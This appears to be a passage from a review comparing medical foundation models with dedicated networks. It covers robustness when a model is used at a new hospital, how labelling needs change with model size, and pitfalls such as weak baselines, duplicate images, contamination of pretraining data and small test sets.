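A clinical model with 770 million parameters did slightly better than a general model about four times its size. The smaller size matters to a hospital that has to run the model on its own computers for every note it files.

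These results look very different from those of Jeong and colleagues, who found that medical training brought no benefit on notes. The T5 models were trained on real notes, whereas most of the models in the later study were trained on articles and exam questions. Model size may also matter, because pretraining on notes helped the larger T5 less (2.3, 4.5 and 3.4 points on the three tasks) than the smaller one (3.7, 4.8 and 5.8 points). If the benefit keeps shrinking as models grow, little would remain at 7 billion parameters and above, the sizes Jeong and colleagues tested. The clinical T5 models also had an advantage that a hospital elsewhere might not get, because their pretraining notes came from MIMIC, the same Boston hospital records used for all three tasks.

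GPT-3 is now several generations out of date, and its defeat says little about current models. The error model used earlier shows how sensitive the outcome is. Suppose a small fine-tuned model has an error of 0.06 + 1.6/√n after training on n labelled notes. A prompted model needs no training labels, so its error is the same whatever n is. The small model catches up at the following points:

| Error of the prompted model | Labelled notes the small model needs |
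|---|---|
| 22% | 100 |
| 14% | 400 |
| 10% | 1,600 |
| 8% | 6,400 |
| 6% or less | It never catches up |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any curve of this shape. Each improvement in general models raises the number of labels the small model needs to match them, and the last few points of accuracy raise it the most. A crossover measured in 2023, or even a year ago, is therefore probably too low for a project starting now.

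A hospital needs some labelled notes in either case, to check how often the prompted model is wrong on the hospital's own records. If the model is right on about 90% of 300 labelled notes, the hospital would know the model's true accuracy to within 3 or 4 percentage points. If that accuracy is good enough, the hospital can stop labelling. If not, it can fine-tune a small model on some of the 300 notes, test both models on the rest, and see whether the gap is small enough to justify labelling more. Even if the two are equally accurate, the small model may be worth having because it costs far less to run on millions of notes and the notes never have to leave the hospital.

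## Does the advantage hold at a new hospital?

An adapted foundation model usually keeps its lead at a new hospital, and the lead is often larger there than at the hospital that supplied the training data. But the model may still perform too poorly to use there. In a 2026 comparison of mammography models, every model did so badly on images from other countries that the best one's lead mattered very little.

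### What changes between hospitals

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Different scanners can cause it by showing the same organ with different brightness and sharpness. One hospital may also take CT slices 1 mm thick and another 5 mm, or the two may inject contrast dye at different times. Patients also differ between hospitals in age and in how advanced their disease is when they arrive.

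Annotators also differ in how they outline tumours. If one team draws tightly and another includes a one-pixel margin, their outlines of a round tumour 20 pixels across overlap with a Dice of only 0.90, although each is right by its own standard. A model that copied the first team perfectly would lose 10 Dice points at the second team's hospital.

An in-domain test can't reveal most of this because the test images share the training images' peculiarities. Suppose hospital A supplies 90 slides of one cancer and 10 of another, hospital B supplies the reverse, and the two laboratories stain their slides differently. A classifier that recognises only the stain will be right 90% of the time on the training slides, and about as often on a random sample held back for testing. If both hospitals later send equal numbers of each cancer, its accuracy falls to 50%.

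### An adapted DINOv2 against two U-Nets

Kutlusan and Li also compared their adapted model, DINOv2-Small with rank-32 LoRA, with two networks trained from scratch. This LoRA setting had done best on in-domain validation images. The other two networks were a plain U-Net and a U-Net with residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers). Each had about 8 million parameters and followed nnU-Net's training recipe. All three models learned to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions from the same images.

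On new polyp images from the training sources, the average Dice was 0.880 for the plain U-Net, 0.878 for DINOv2 and 0.872 for the residual U-Net. On breast ultrasound, both U-Nets scored higher than DINOv2 (0.818 and 0.824 against 0.803), but the test had only 54 images, which were also used to decide when to stop training. There was no in-domain test for skin.

On images from elsewhere, DINOv2 led on all eight test sets:

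| Outside test set | Plain U-Net | Residual U-Net | DINOv2 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, CVC-ColonDB | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.769 |
| Polyps, ETIS | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.698 |
| Polyps, CVC-T | 0.841 | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| Breast, BrEaST | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Breast, BUS-UCLM | 0.632 | 0.598 | 0.705 |
| Skin, ISIC 2016 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Skin, ISIC 2017 | 0.834 | 0.836 | 0.872 |
| Skin, PH2 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.925 |

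The leads range from 0.008 to 0.107. Two of the sixteen, both over the plain U-Net on skin images, are within the run-to-run variation of 0.013. CVC-T is the duplicate set mentioned earlier, so it adds no independent evidence. The two ISIC sets come from the same archive as the skin training images, so the shift is mild.

The U-Nets here were not the usual weak baselines. The plain U-Net scored more than 20 points higher on CVC-ColonDB than a published U-Net, which scored 0.512 under the same protocol, and most of that difference probably comes from the training recipe. But neither U-Net here was pretrained. Kutlusan and Li didn't test an ImageNet-pretrained U-Net, which might have closed part of the gap.

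Models designed for polyps do better than all three. SAM-Mamba, which combines a large pretrained encoder with a decoder built for the task, reached 0.853 on CVC-ColonDB and 0.848 on ETIS. A team that cares only about polyps can therefore use both pretraining and a dedicated design.

### Coarser boundaries and missed polyps

DINOv2 scored higher on overlap, but its outlines were often less accurate. Kutlusan and Li measured this with normalised surface Dice, the share of points on the predicted and reference outlines that lie within 2 pixels of the other outline, for an image 224 pixels wide. In domain, both U-Nets beat DINOv2 on this measure on every polyp and breast set, by up to 0.14. A U-Net was also better on four of the eight outside sets.

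The likely reason is resolution. DINOv2 divides a 224-pixel image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches, and the minimal decoder can't recover much detail within a patch. On all three sets of skin images, DINOv2 produced better boundaries than the residual U-Net at 392 pixels, where the grid is 28 × 28, but worse ones when the researchers trained at 224 pixels.

Small polyps cause a more serious problem. DINOv2 outlined nothing in 13 polyp images, compared with four for the residual U-Net and none for the plain U-Net. With only 130 training images, DINOv2 missed the polyp in 96 of the 576 images in CVC-ColonDB and ETIS, while the residual U-Net missed one. Yet DINOv2's average Dice on the outside polyp sets was 19 points higher, so a team with few labels that chose by average Dice alone would pick the model that missed the polyp in a sixth of the images.

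The comparison is a little unfair to DINOv2, because every test image contains a lesion, so a model that always outlines something is never penalised for a false alarm. The U-Nets' partial outlines were also often poor. On the images in which at least one version of DINOv2 found nothing, the plain U-Net's average Dice was 0.37. If every outside polyp image with a Dice below 0.1 is counted as a failure, DINOv2 failed on 48, the plain U-Net on 54 and the residual U-Net on 69.

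### More labels from the same hospital

Kutlusan and Li then repeated the comparison with smaller training sets. The table gives DINOv2's lead over the residual U-Net in Dice points, so a negative number means the U-Net was ahead.

| Task | Training images | Lead in domain | Lead on outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 130 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Polyps | 326 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Polyps | 652 | 4.2 | 13.2 |
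| Polyps | 1,305 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Breast | 119 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| Breast | 239 | −0.3 | 7.0 |
| Breast | 479 | −2.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin | 518 | not tested | 1.3 |
| Skin | 1,037 | not tested | −0.1 |
| Skin | 2,075 | not tested | 0.5 |

For polyps, more labelled images nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of model in domain. Out of domain, they shrank the gap by two thirds, but 6.6 points remained with every available image. For breast lesions, the U-Net had caught up in domain with 119 images but was still far behind out of domain with 479. More images from one hospital mostly teach a network more about that hospital's images, so they are a poor substitute for images from a second hospital.

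The saving in labels therefore depends on the test set. On the outside polyp sets, DINOv2 scored 0.744 with 326 training images, while the plain and residual U-Nets scored 0.737 and 0.712 with 1,305. The U-Nets would thus need roughly 4 or more times as many images to match DINOv2. In domain, they would need only 2 to 2.4 times as many, estimated by interpolating between their scores with 326 and 1,305 images.

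The size of the training set doesn't predict the gap from one task to another. With 518 skin images the outside gap was 1.3 points, and with 652 polyp images it was ten times larger. (The skin runs in this table used the lower resolution. At full resolution, DINOv2 led the residual U-Net by 1.6 to 3.6 points.) How different the new images look doesn't predict the gap well either. By one measure, computed from DINOv2's embeddings, CVC-T was the polyp set furthest from the training images but also the easiest.

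Most rows of the table come from single runs, so they could be off by a few points. In a separate search for better U-Net settings with the same 326 polyp images, the best setting trailed DINOv2 by 10.3 points on the outside sets, not 13.5. In the same search, heavier augmentation raised the residual U-Net's Dice by 0.8 points in domain and by 5.7 outside. A team that tuned its U-Net only on in-domain images might well have decided the heavier augmentation wasn't worth the trouble.

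### nnFoundation under domain shift

Harsy and colleagues tested nnFoundation in the same way on 3D scans. They fine-tuned each model on one source and tested it on another, in seven settings covering the heart, pancreas, spine, bladder cancer and brain tumours. The table shows average Dice scores.

| Model | In domain | Outside | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation, convolutional | 0.849 | 0.749 | 88.2% |
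| nnFoundation, transformer | 0.822 | 0.727 | 88.5% |
| Merlin | 0.829 | 0.705 | 85.1% |
| Convolutional network from scratch | 0.824 | 0.704 | 85.4% |
| nnU-Net, default settings | 0.827 | 0.700 | 84.7% |
| CT-FM | 0.821 | 0.682 | 83.1% |

The pretrained convolutional network scored 4.5 points higher on outside data than the same network trained from scratch (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.4). It was already 2.5 points ahead on in-domain data, so only about 2 points of its lead reflect extra robustness, and even those are uncertain. The table, which uses the paper's detailed results, shows a difference in the share of in-domain accuracy each network retained on outside data, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. The paper's main text gives a smaller difference, with shares of 88.8% and 87.4%.

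The results behind the averages also vary considerably. On heart MRI, the lead grew from 0.6 points in domain to 3.7 at a hospital left out of training. On the spine, it grew from 5.6 to 11.2, and that setting alone accounts for over a third of the total gain on outside data. On the pancreas, the two networks were level in domain and 1.0 point apart on outside data.

Harsy and colleagues fine-tuned for only 150 epochs in these tests, to limit overfitting to the first source. This short training probably exaggerated the pretrained network's advantage, as it may have in the low-data experiments.

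Pretraining alone doesn't make a model robust. Of the seven earlier foundation models, only Merlin matched the from-scratch network on outside data, and the other six scored between 0.549 and 0.682. Kutlusan and Li's results look much more favourable to pretraining, but their U-Nets learned from 2D images with one lesion outlined in each. A 3D scan gives a from-scratch network far more to learn from, which may be why the from-scratch network here performed better than their U-Nets.

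A new hospital can also label some of its own scans and fine-tune a model on them. When outside partners did this with nnFoundation, pretraining added 4.2 Dice points on average with a tenth of their training data and 1.1 points with all of it.

### Pathology encoders that recognise the hospital

Pathology slides differ to an unusual degree depending on where they were made. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol among the causes. Pretraining on slides from many hospitals has so far not taught encoders to ignore these differences.

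*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten public encoders and found that all of them strongly represent the hospital a slide came from. It introduced a robustness index, which measures whether biology or the hospital has more influence on which images an encoder places close together. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), only Virchow2 had an index above 1, meaning biology outweighed the hospital. The other nine encoders' embeddings could be used to predict the hospital with 93 to 99% accuracy.

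This information can do harm only if the classifier trained on top of the encoder uses it, and the study found that the classifiers did. When they got a cancer type wrong, images of other cancers from the same hospital had typically misled them, as with the stain classifier in the example above.

Larger pretraining sets seem to help somewhat. In a later analysis of 20 encoders by Kömen and colleagues, also described in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, robustness rose with the amount of pretraining data (correlation 0.69), but no encoder was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the embeddings for each hospital did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

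These results count against the idea that broad pretraining solves the problem, but they don't show that dedicated networks do better. A network trained from scratch on slides from two hospitals can learn each hospital's stain just as easily. To compare the two approaches, a study would have to train both on the same slides and test them at a hospital whose slides were in neither model's training data.

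### Mammograms from four countries

In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) ran a comparison of this kind, though their dedicated network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They compared it with DINOv2, RAD-DINO and two models pretrained on mammograms, Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM. They fully fine-tuned all five on digitised American film mammograms to detect cancer, then tested them on images from China, India and the UK.

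On the American images, the ResNet-50 had the highest AUROC at 0.867, ahead of Mammo-CLIP (0.847), Mammo-FM (0.846), DINOv2 (0.813) and RAD-DINO (0.703). It lost this lead on the images from other countries. Mammo-CLIP beat it by 0.612 to 0.568 on the Chinese images and by 0.644 to 0.547 on the Indian images, where Mammo-FM also beat it. On the British images, Mammo-FM scored highest, with 0.681 against the ResNet-50's 0.630, but there were only 322 images, so the difference could be due to chance.

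The model that did best on the American images was beaten on images from other countries, much as the U-Nets were. General pretraining did not prevent this kind of failure, since DINOv2 scored 0.504 on the Chinese images, about the same as guessing. Pretraining on mammograms helped, but too little to matter to a patient. With the cut-off set so that 95% of images without cancer came out negative, the ResNet-50 detected 47% of the cancers on American images but only 11 to 14% elsewhere, where no model detected more than 22%.

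Several features of the study probably exaggerate the drop. Gabbualoy and colleagues picked each model's best training epoch on the same 714 American images that supplied the in-domain scores, which inflates those scores. The four collections differ not only in patients' nationality but also in detector technology, how doctors confirmed the diagnoses and the share of cancers (from 16% to 70%), so the results don't show that models fail because patients are Chinese or Indian. All five models were also trained in much the same way, which didn't suit the transformers. DINOv2 scored about 0.6 in domain until the researchers lowered its learning rate. They concluded that RAD-DINO had not learned the task and left it out of the foreign tests.

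The predicted risks were even less reliable than the rankings. On the Chinese images, Mammo-CLIP's probabilities were off by 40 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes overconfident predictions more moderate, reduced this only to 35 percentage points when fitted on the American images. A hospital that wants usable probabilities will have to collect some labels of its own, whichever model it chooses.

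### Does every group of patients benefit?

An average can also hide groups of patients for whom the advantage is smaller or reversed. Gabbualoy and colleagues split the American mammograms by breast density, because dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and makes it harder to see on the image. The ResNet-50 led in the two least dense groups. In extremely dense breasts, Mammo-FM scored 0.870 and the ResNet-50 0.842, but that group had only 140 images and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The researchers also tried to improve predictions for women with dense breasts by weighting their images differently when training the ResNet-50, but this lowered the overall AUROC by 0.031 to 0.061 and made the predicted risks less accurate.

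On the outside polyp sets, DINOv2 led the better U-Net by 1.9 Dice points for the smallest third of polyps and by 5.1 to 5.5 points for the rest. In breast ultrasound, its lead was about the same for lesions of every size.

None of the three comparisons with dedicated networks reports results by sex, age or ethnicity, and Harsy and colleagues say they did no formal fairness audit. Their closest test to this was one of seven transfer settings, in which models trained on a standard collection of brain tumour scans outlined tumours in African patients. The convolutional nnFoundation scored 0.716 there, down from 0.809 in domain, while the default nnU-Net, with no pretraining, scored 0.714.

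## How far can the published comparisons be trusted?

Published comparisons can usually show whether pretraining helps a great deal, but they can't show whether a lead of one or two points is real, and leads that small are very common. The largest measured bias comes from weak baselines, which make foundation models look better than they are. Test images in the pretraining data also flatter foundation models, though the few attempts to measure this effect found little. Poor tuning and chance can favour either kind of model.

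### The same U-Net, trained better

In the polyp experiments from the previous section, Kutlusan and Li's plain U-Net scored 0.226 Dice higher on CVC-ColonDB and 0.234 higher on ETIS than a published U-Net of similar design. This gain came mainly from a modern training recipe, without any pretraining, and few papers claim a gain that large from pretraining.

| Outside polyp set | DINOv2's lead over the published U-Net | DINOv2's lead over the well-trained U-Net |
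|---|---|---|
| CVC-ColonDB | 25.7 points | 3.1 points |
| ETIS | 30.0 points | 6.6 points |

A team that copied the published scores into its results table would have overstated the foundation model's lead by a factor of four to eight.

The problem is older than foundation models. In *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024), Isensee, Wald and colleagues tested 19 segmentation set-ups, nearly all trained from scratch, on six 3D datasets. The original nnU-Net, released in 2018, beat all four transformer-based networks on five of the six datasets, although several newer designs had been reported to beat U-Nets. U-Mamba, which adds a newer type of layer to a U-Net, did no better than the same network without those layers, so its reported gain had come from the improved U-Net around them.

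Isensee and colleagues list as a pitfall comparing a pretrained new model with baselines that start from random weights. They created nnU-Net, so they had an interest in the result, but in a later test seven existing 3D foundation models also failed to beat it. nnU-Net has also improved since 2018, so beating the original version is no longer enough. On kidney tumours, a larger preset scored 88.2, against 86.0 for the original, but took about four times as long to train.

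### Settings that hurt the foundation model

Bad settings can also make a foundation model look worse than it is. This happened at first with Kutlusan and Li's full fine-tuning and with DINOv2 on mammograms.

A statistically significant result can still depend on the settings the researchers chose. When Kutlusan and Li raised LoRA's rank from 8 to 32, the winner on one set of skin images changed from full fine-tuning to LoRA, and both results were significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002). A reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to doubt it. The p-values account for chance in the test images but not for the choice of rank.

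Prompts, like other settings, can be tuned on the test set. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026) tested phrases for detecting COVID-19 on chest CT scans with a model that matches images to text. On the MosMed collection, a phrase fixed in advance gave an AUROC of 0.950, while the best of about a dozen candidates, picked using the test labels, gave 0.970. A team that picked its phrase this way and reported the result as "zero-shot" would have an unfair advantage of 0.02.

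### Duplicate images

All 60 polyp images in CVC-T also appear in CVC-ColonDB. Kutlusan and Li found the overlap by comparing the pixels directly. A check for identical files misses it because the files differ even though the pixels are the same.

The duplicates inflate every model's scores because these 60 images are easy. Without CVC-T, DINOv2's average Dice on the outside sets falls from 0.778 to 0.734, and the plain U-Net's falls from 0.737 to 0.685. DINOv2's lead over the U-Net changes much less, from 4.1 to 4.9 points.

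Duplicates do more harm when one copy is in the training data. BUSI, a popular breast ultrasound collection, has 647 images with lesions. Kutlusan and Li computed a perceptual hash for each, a short fingerprint that barely changes when somebody resizes or recompresses the image. They used the hashes to sort 212 images into 98 groups of near-duplicates, then kept one image from each group and removed the other 114. That number ranged from 89 to 137, depending on how similar two fingerprints had to be to count as a match. In the four groups they inspected, the same scan appeared twice with different outlines.

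They removed these images before any training, so they didn't measure how the duplicates would have affected the scores. Related work suggests the effect can be large. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 pathology study in which putting patches from the same patient on both sides of the split inflated results by up to 41 percentage points. Such a leak can help both dedicated and foundation models.

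### Test images in the pretraining data

Developers gather pretraining images from the web, journal articles and public datasets, which may include the datasets that other teams use as tests. *UltraBench 2* notes that some of the ultrasound models it evaluates were pretrained on datasets in the benchmark. A network trained from scratch has had no pretraining, so this overlap favours the foundation model.

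Overlap between pretraining and test data should matter most when the pretraining data include the answer, such as the report on a test scan, but images alone can still help the encoder. *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?* (2023) pretrained a network, without labels, on the same datasets it later had to classify. This network beat DINOv2 when the weights were frozen, but DINOv2 did better with full fine-tuning. The benefit of pretraining on similar images may therefore mostly disappear when a team fine-tunes the whole model.

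If the pretraining data are public, researchers can check them for test cases by matching patient identifiers or image fingerprints, or by comparing embeddings. Zhang and colleagues matched patient identifiers in the data used to train and test models that answer questions about pathology slides. Most of the slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. One popular training set, WSI-Bench, included 92.3% of the patients in one test and all of the patients in another.

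They then tested WSI-LLaVA, a model trained on that set, on patients it had and hadn't trained on. In four groups of questions, it was 3.4 to 7.5 points more accurate on the familiar patients. But the groups overlap, and the largest gap comes from a group with only 14 questions about unfamiliar patients. One more correct answer to those questions would have cut the gap from 7.5 points to 0.4.

Their comparison across models is no stronger. On the first of those tests, PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% even though 94.3% of the test patients were in its training data, while SlideChat scored 81.2% with none of them in its training data. Other differences between the models clearly affect the scores more than the overlap does.

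A similar audit of radiology questions found no consistent benefit. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared test images with 1.85 million figures from medical journals. In the SLAKE test, 19.8% of the images had a very close match. The researchers inspected the matches by eye and found that nearly all showed the same view of a different patient. Two of the four models tested gave the correct answers slightly higher probability on the matched images, and the other two slightly lower.

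When a model's pretraining data are secret, researchers can test only its behaviour. A model that has memorised a file of questions should predict them better in their published order than in a shuffled one. Xu and colleagues ran this test on five models and found that all five had probably trained on a public copy of another question set, OmniMedVQA, though the evidence was weaker for MedGemma. Two other detection methods also flagged BLIP-2, an older general model with no known training on medical questions, so a positive result from either method is weak evidence.

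Many papers can only argue that contamination is unlikely. *CheXGenBench* (2025) points out that access to the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR requires a signed agreement, which should keep it out of data scraped from the web. That is reasonable for general models, but developers of medical models can sign the agreement too. *PRIMA* (2026) checked the published data lists of two of its pretrained components but acknowledges that outsiders cannot audit the training data of the third, the language model Qwen3. *OpenMidnight* (2026) notes that unpublished data and code also make it hard for other teams to reproduce the leading pathology models.

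### How precise is an AUROC from 100 patients?

Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.85 on 50 patients with a disease and 50 without. A standard formula, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, gives the standard error (SE):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (p × n)

Here A is the AUROC, p and n are the numbers of positive and negative cases, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Filling in the numbers gives

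SE² = (0.1275 + 49 × 0.0166 + 49 × 0.0586) / 2,500 = 0.0015

so the standard error is 0.039. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or 0.77 to 0.93. Narrowing it to ±0.02 would take about 730 patients of each kind.

Two models tested on the same patients share some of their sampling error, so the difference between their scores is more certain than either score. If the errors in their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the interval on the difference is about ±0.05. Even then, a lead of 0.03 on these 100 patients could easily be due to chance.

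Leads in published papers are often small. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the lead was statistically significant. The typical lead was 0.01 in accuracy or Dice, and the typical test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

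An accuracy lead of 0.01 on 500 images is a difference of five images. If two equally good models disagreed on about 50 of the 500, one of them would lead by at least five images about half the time.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the chance that each winning method was no better than the runner-up. It was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. This doesn't mean that 86% of the classification claims are false. The estimates also rely on other datasets for how often two models fail on the same cases, because papers seldom report that. Establishing a lead of 0.01 would take test sets at least 8 times larger for classification and 10 times larger for segmentation. Until test sets are that large, published comparisons will tend to favour the newest model by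 chance, because researchers tend to publish when their new model wins.

### Repeated runs and lucky draws

Training also adds noise. When Kutlusan and Li repeated a run with the same random seed, Dice changed by up to 0.013. The seed had not fixed the random changes made to the training images, and some calculations on graphics chips vary from run to run. Since most of their comparisons used single runs, they did not interpret differences below 0.013 in those comparisons. That rule is sensible, but a single repeat gives only a rough estimate of the noise.

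Some datasets are too noisy to separate good methods from bad. *nnU-Net Revisited* found that on BTCV, a set of 30 abdominal scans, a single method's score varied more between parts of the dataset than average scores varied between methods. On the BraTS brain tumour scans, almost every method scored about the same. Both datasets are popular, and the papers that *nnU-Net Revisited* reviewed used a median of only three datasets.

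With few labels, the choice of training examples can matter more than the choice of model. In the nnFoundation experiments, the choice of ten breast tumour cases changed the score by up to 16 Dice points, about five times the average gain from pretraining. The same problem affected the COVID-19 phrases on the STOIC collection. The fixed phrase had an AUROC of 0.844, while phrases chosen using one labelled scan per class averaged 0.779 over 1,000 random draws. With 32 scans per class, the average rose to 0.836.

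Papers differ greatly in how often they repeat an experiment with different training examples. *Structured Output Regularization* (2025) ran each experiment with 5 or 10 patients per class only once. *Towards Generalist Intelligence in Dentistry* (2025) drew five random samples for each amount of training data. *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 20 draws, with three training runs on each for methods that involve chance, and also reported the average of the four worst draws. That average is especially useful to a hospital, which will have only one set of labelled examples and can't know whether it is a lucky one.

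### Who chooses the tests?

Developers usually test their own models and choose both the tasks and the models to compare against. *UltraBench 2* reports that, as a result, ultrasound models had been tested on different tasks and against different competitors. It tested them on the same 21 tasks and the same test images, with five runs per task. Ultrasound models still did best at classification, but the general-purpose DINOv3 matched them at segmentation.

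Even a broad independent benchmark may leave out the comparison a hospital needs. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) ranks 19 foundation models on 31 tasks, which helps a team choose among them but not decide whether to use one at all.

Researchers also have reasons beyond accuracy for preferring one approach, and *Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) lists several. The main stated motive for using a foundation model is that it needs less data. A well-known model also makes research faster, and its name is a keyword that helps readers recognise the work. Researchers who value novelty, speed or explainability have reasons to build their own model instead. The wish to publish can favour either approach. Baxter and Germani based their list on reasoning, not a survey, so it can't be used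 to estimate how often such motives distort results.

### What happens in real clinics?

The comparisons between foundation models and dedicated models in the earlier sections all used stored data. A few other studies involved clinicians, such as the residents who corrected outlines and the physicians who rated chatbot answers, but they did not measure patient outcomes. This report therefore has no prospective evidence that choosing a foundation model over a dedicated one improves care.

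*Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), TranSpread's August summary of a Chinese review published in July, reports that most of the wider evidence comes from public benchmarks, past patients and controlled settings. The reviewers call for prospective studies that compare clinicians with and without a model and measure reporting time, repeat examinations and patient outcomes. They also warn that a foundation model may do worse than a dedicated system on a clearly defined task.

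Such studies are rare partly because they have to be large. Suppose a dedicated model finds 90% of breast cancers and a foundation model finds 92%. A randomised trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 3,200 cancers in each group. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women screened, that is about 640,000 women per group. Running both models on the same women without showing doctors the results would require fewer women, but it couldn't show whether the better model changes anyone's treatment.

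### What a fair comparison needs

No study described so far meets all the conditions below. Kutlusan and Li come fairly close, with two well-trained baselines, outside test sets and a search for duplicates, but they relied mostly on single runs and tested no pretrained U-Net. A fair comparison would do the following:

- Train the foundation model, the same network from random weights, and the best dedicated pipeline on the same labelled patients. The second shows what pretraining adds, and the third shows whether a hospital should care.
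- Give each model its own search for good settings, with a similar budget, and count the validation labels.
- Develop the method on some datasets and test it on others, as Isensee and colleagues recommend, including data from hospitals that supplied no training or pretraining images.
- List all the pretraining data, search for duplicates by image content as well as by file, and report separate scores for test patients who were and weren't in the pretraining data.
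- Repeat the training with several random draws of patients at each label count, and give an interval for the difference between models, calculated over patients and not over images or video frames.
- Have a team with no stake in either model run the final test, on cases that the developers have never had access to.
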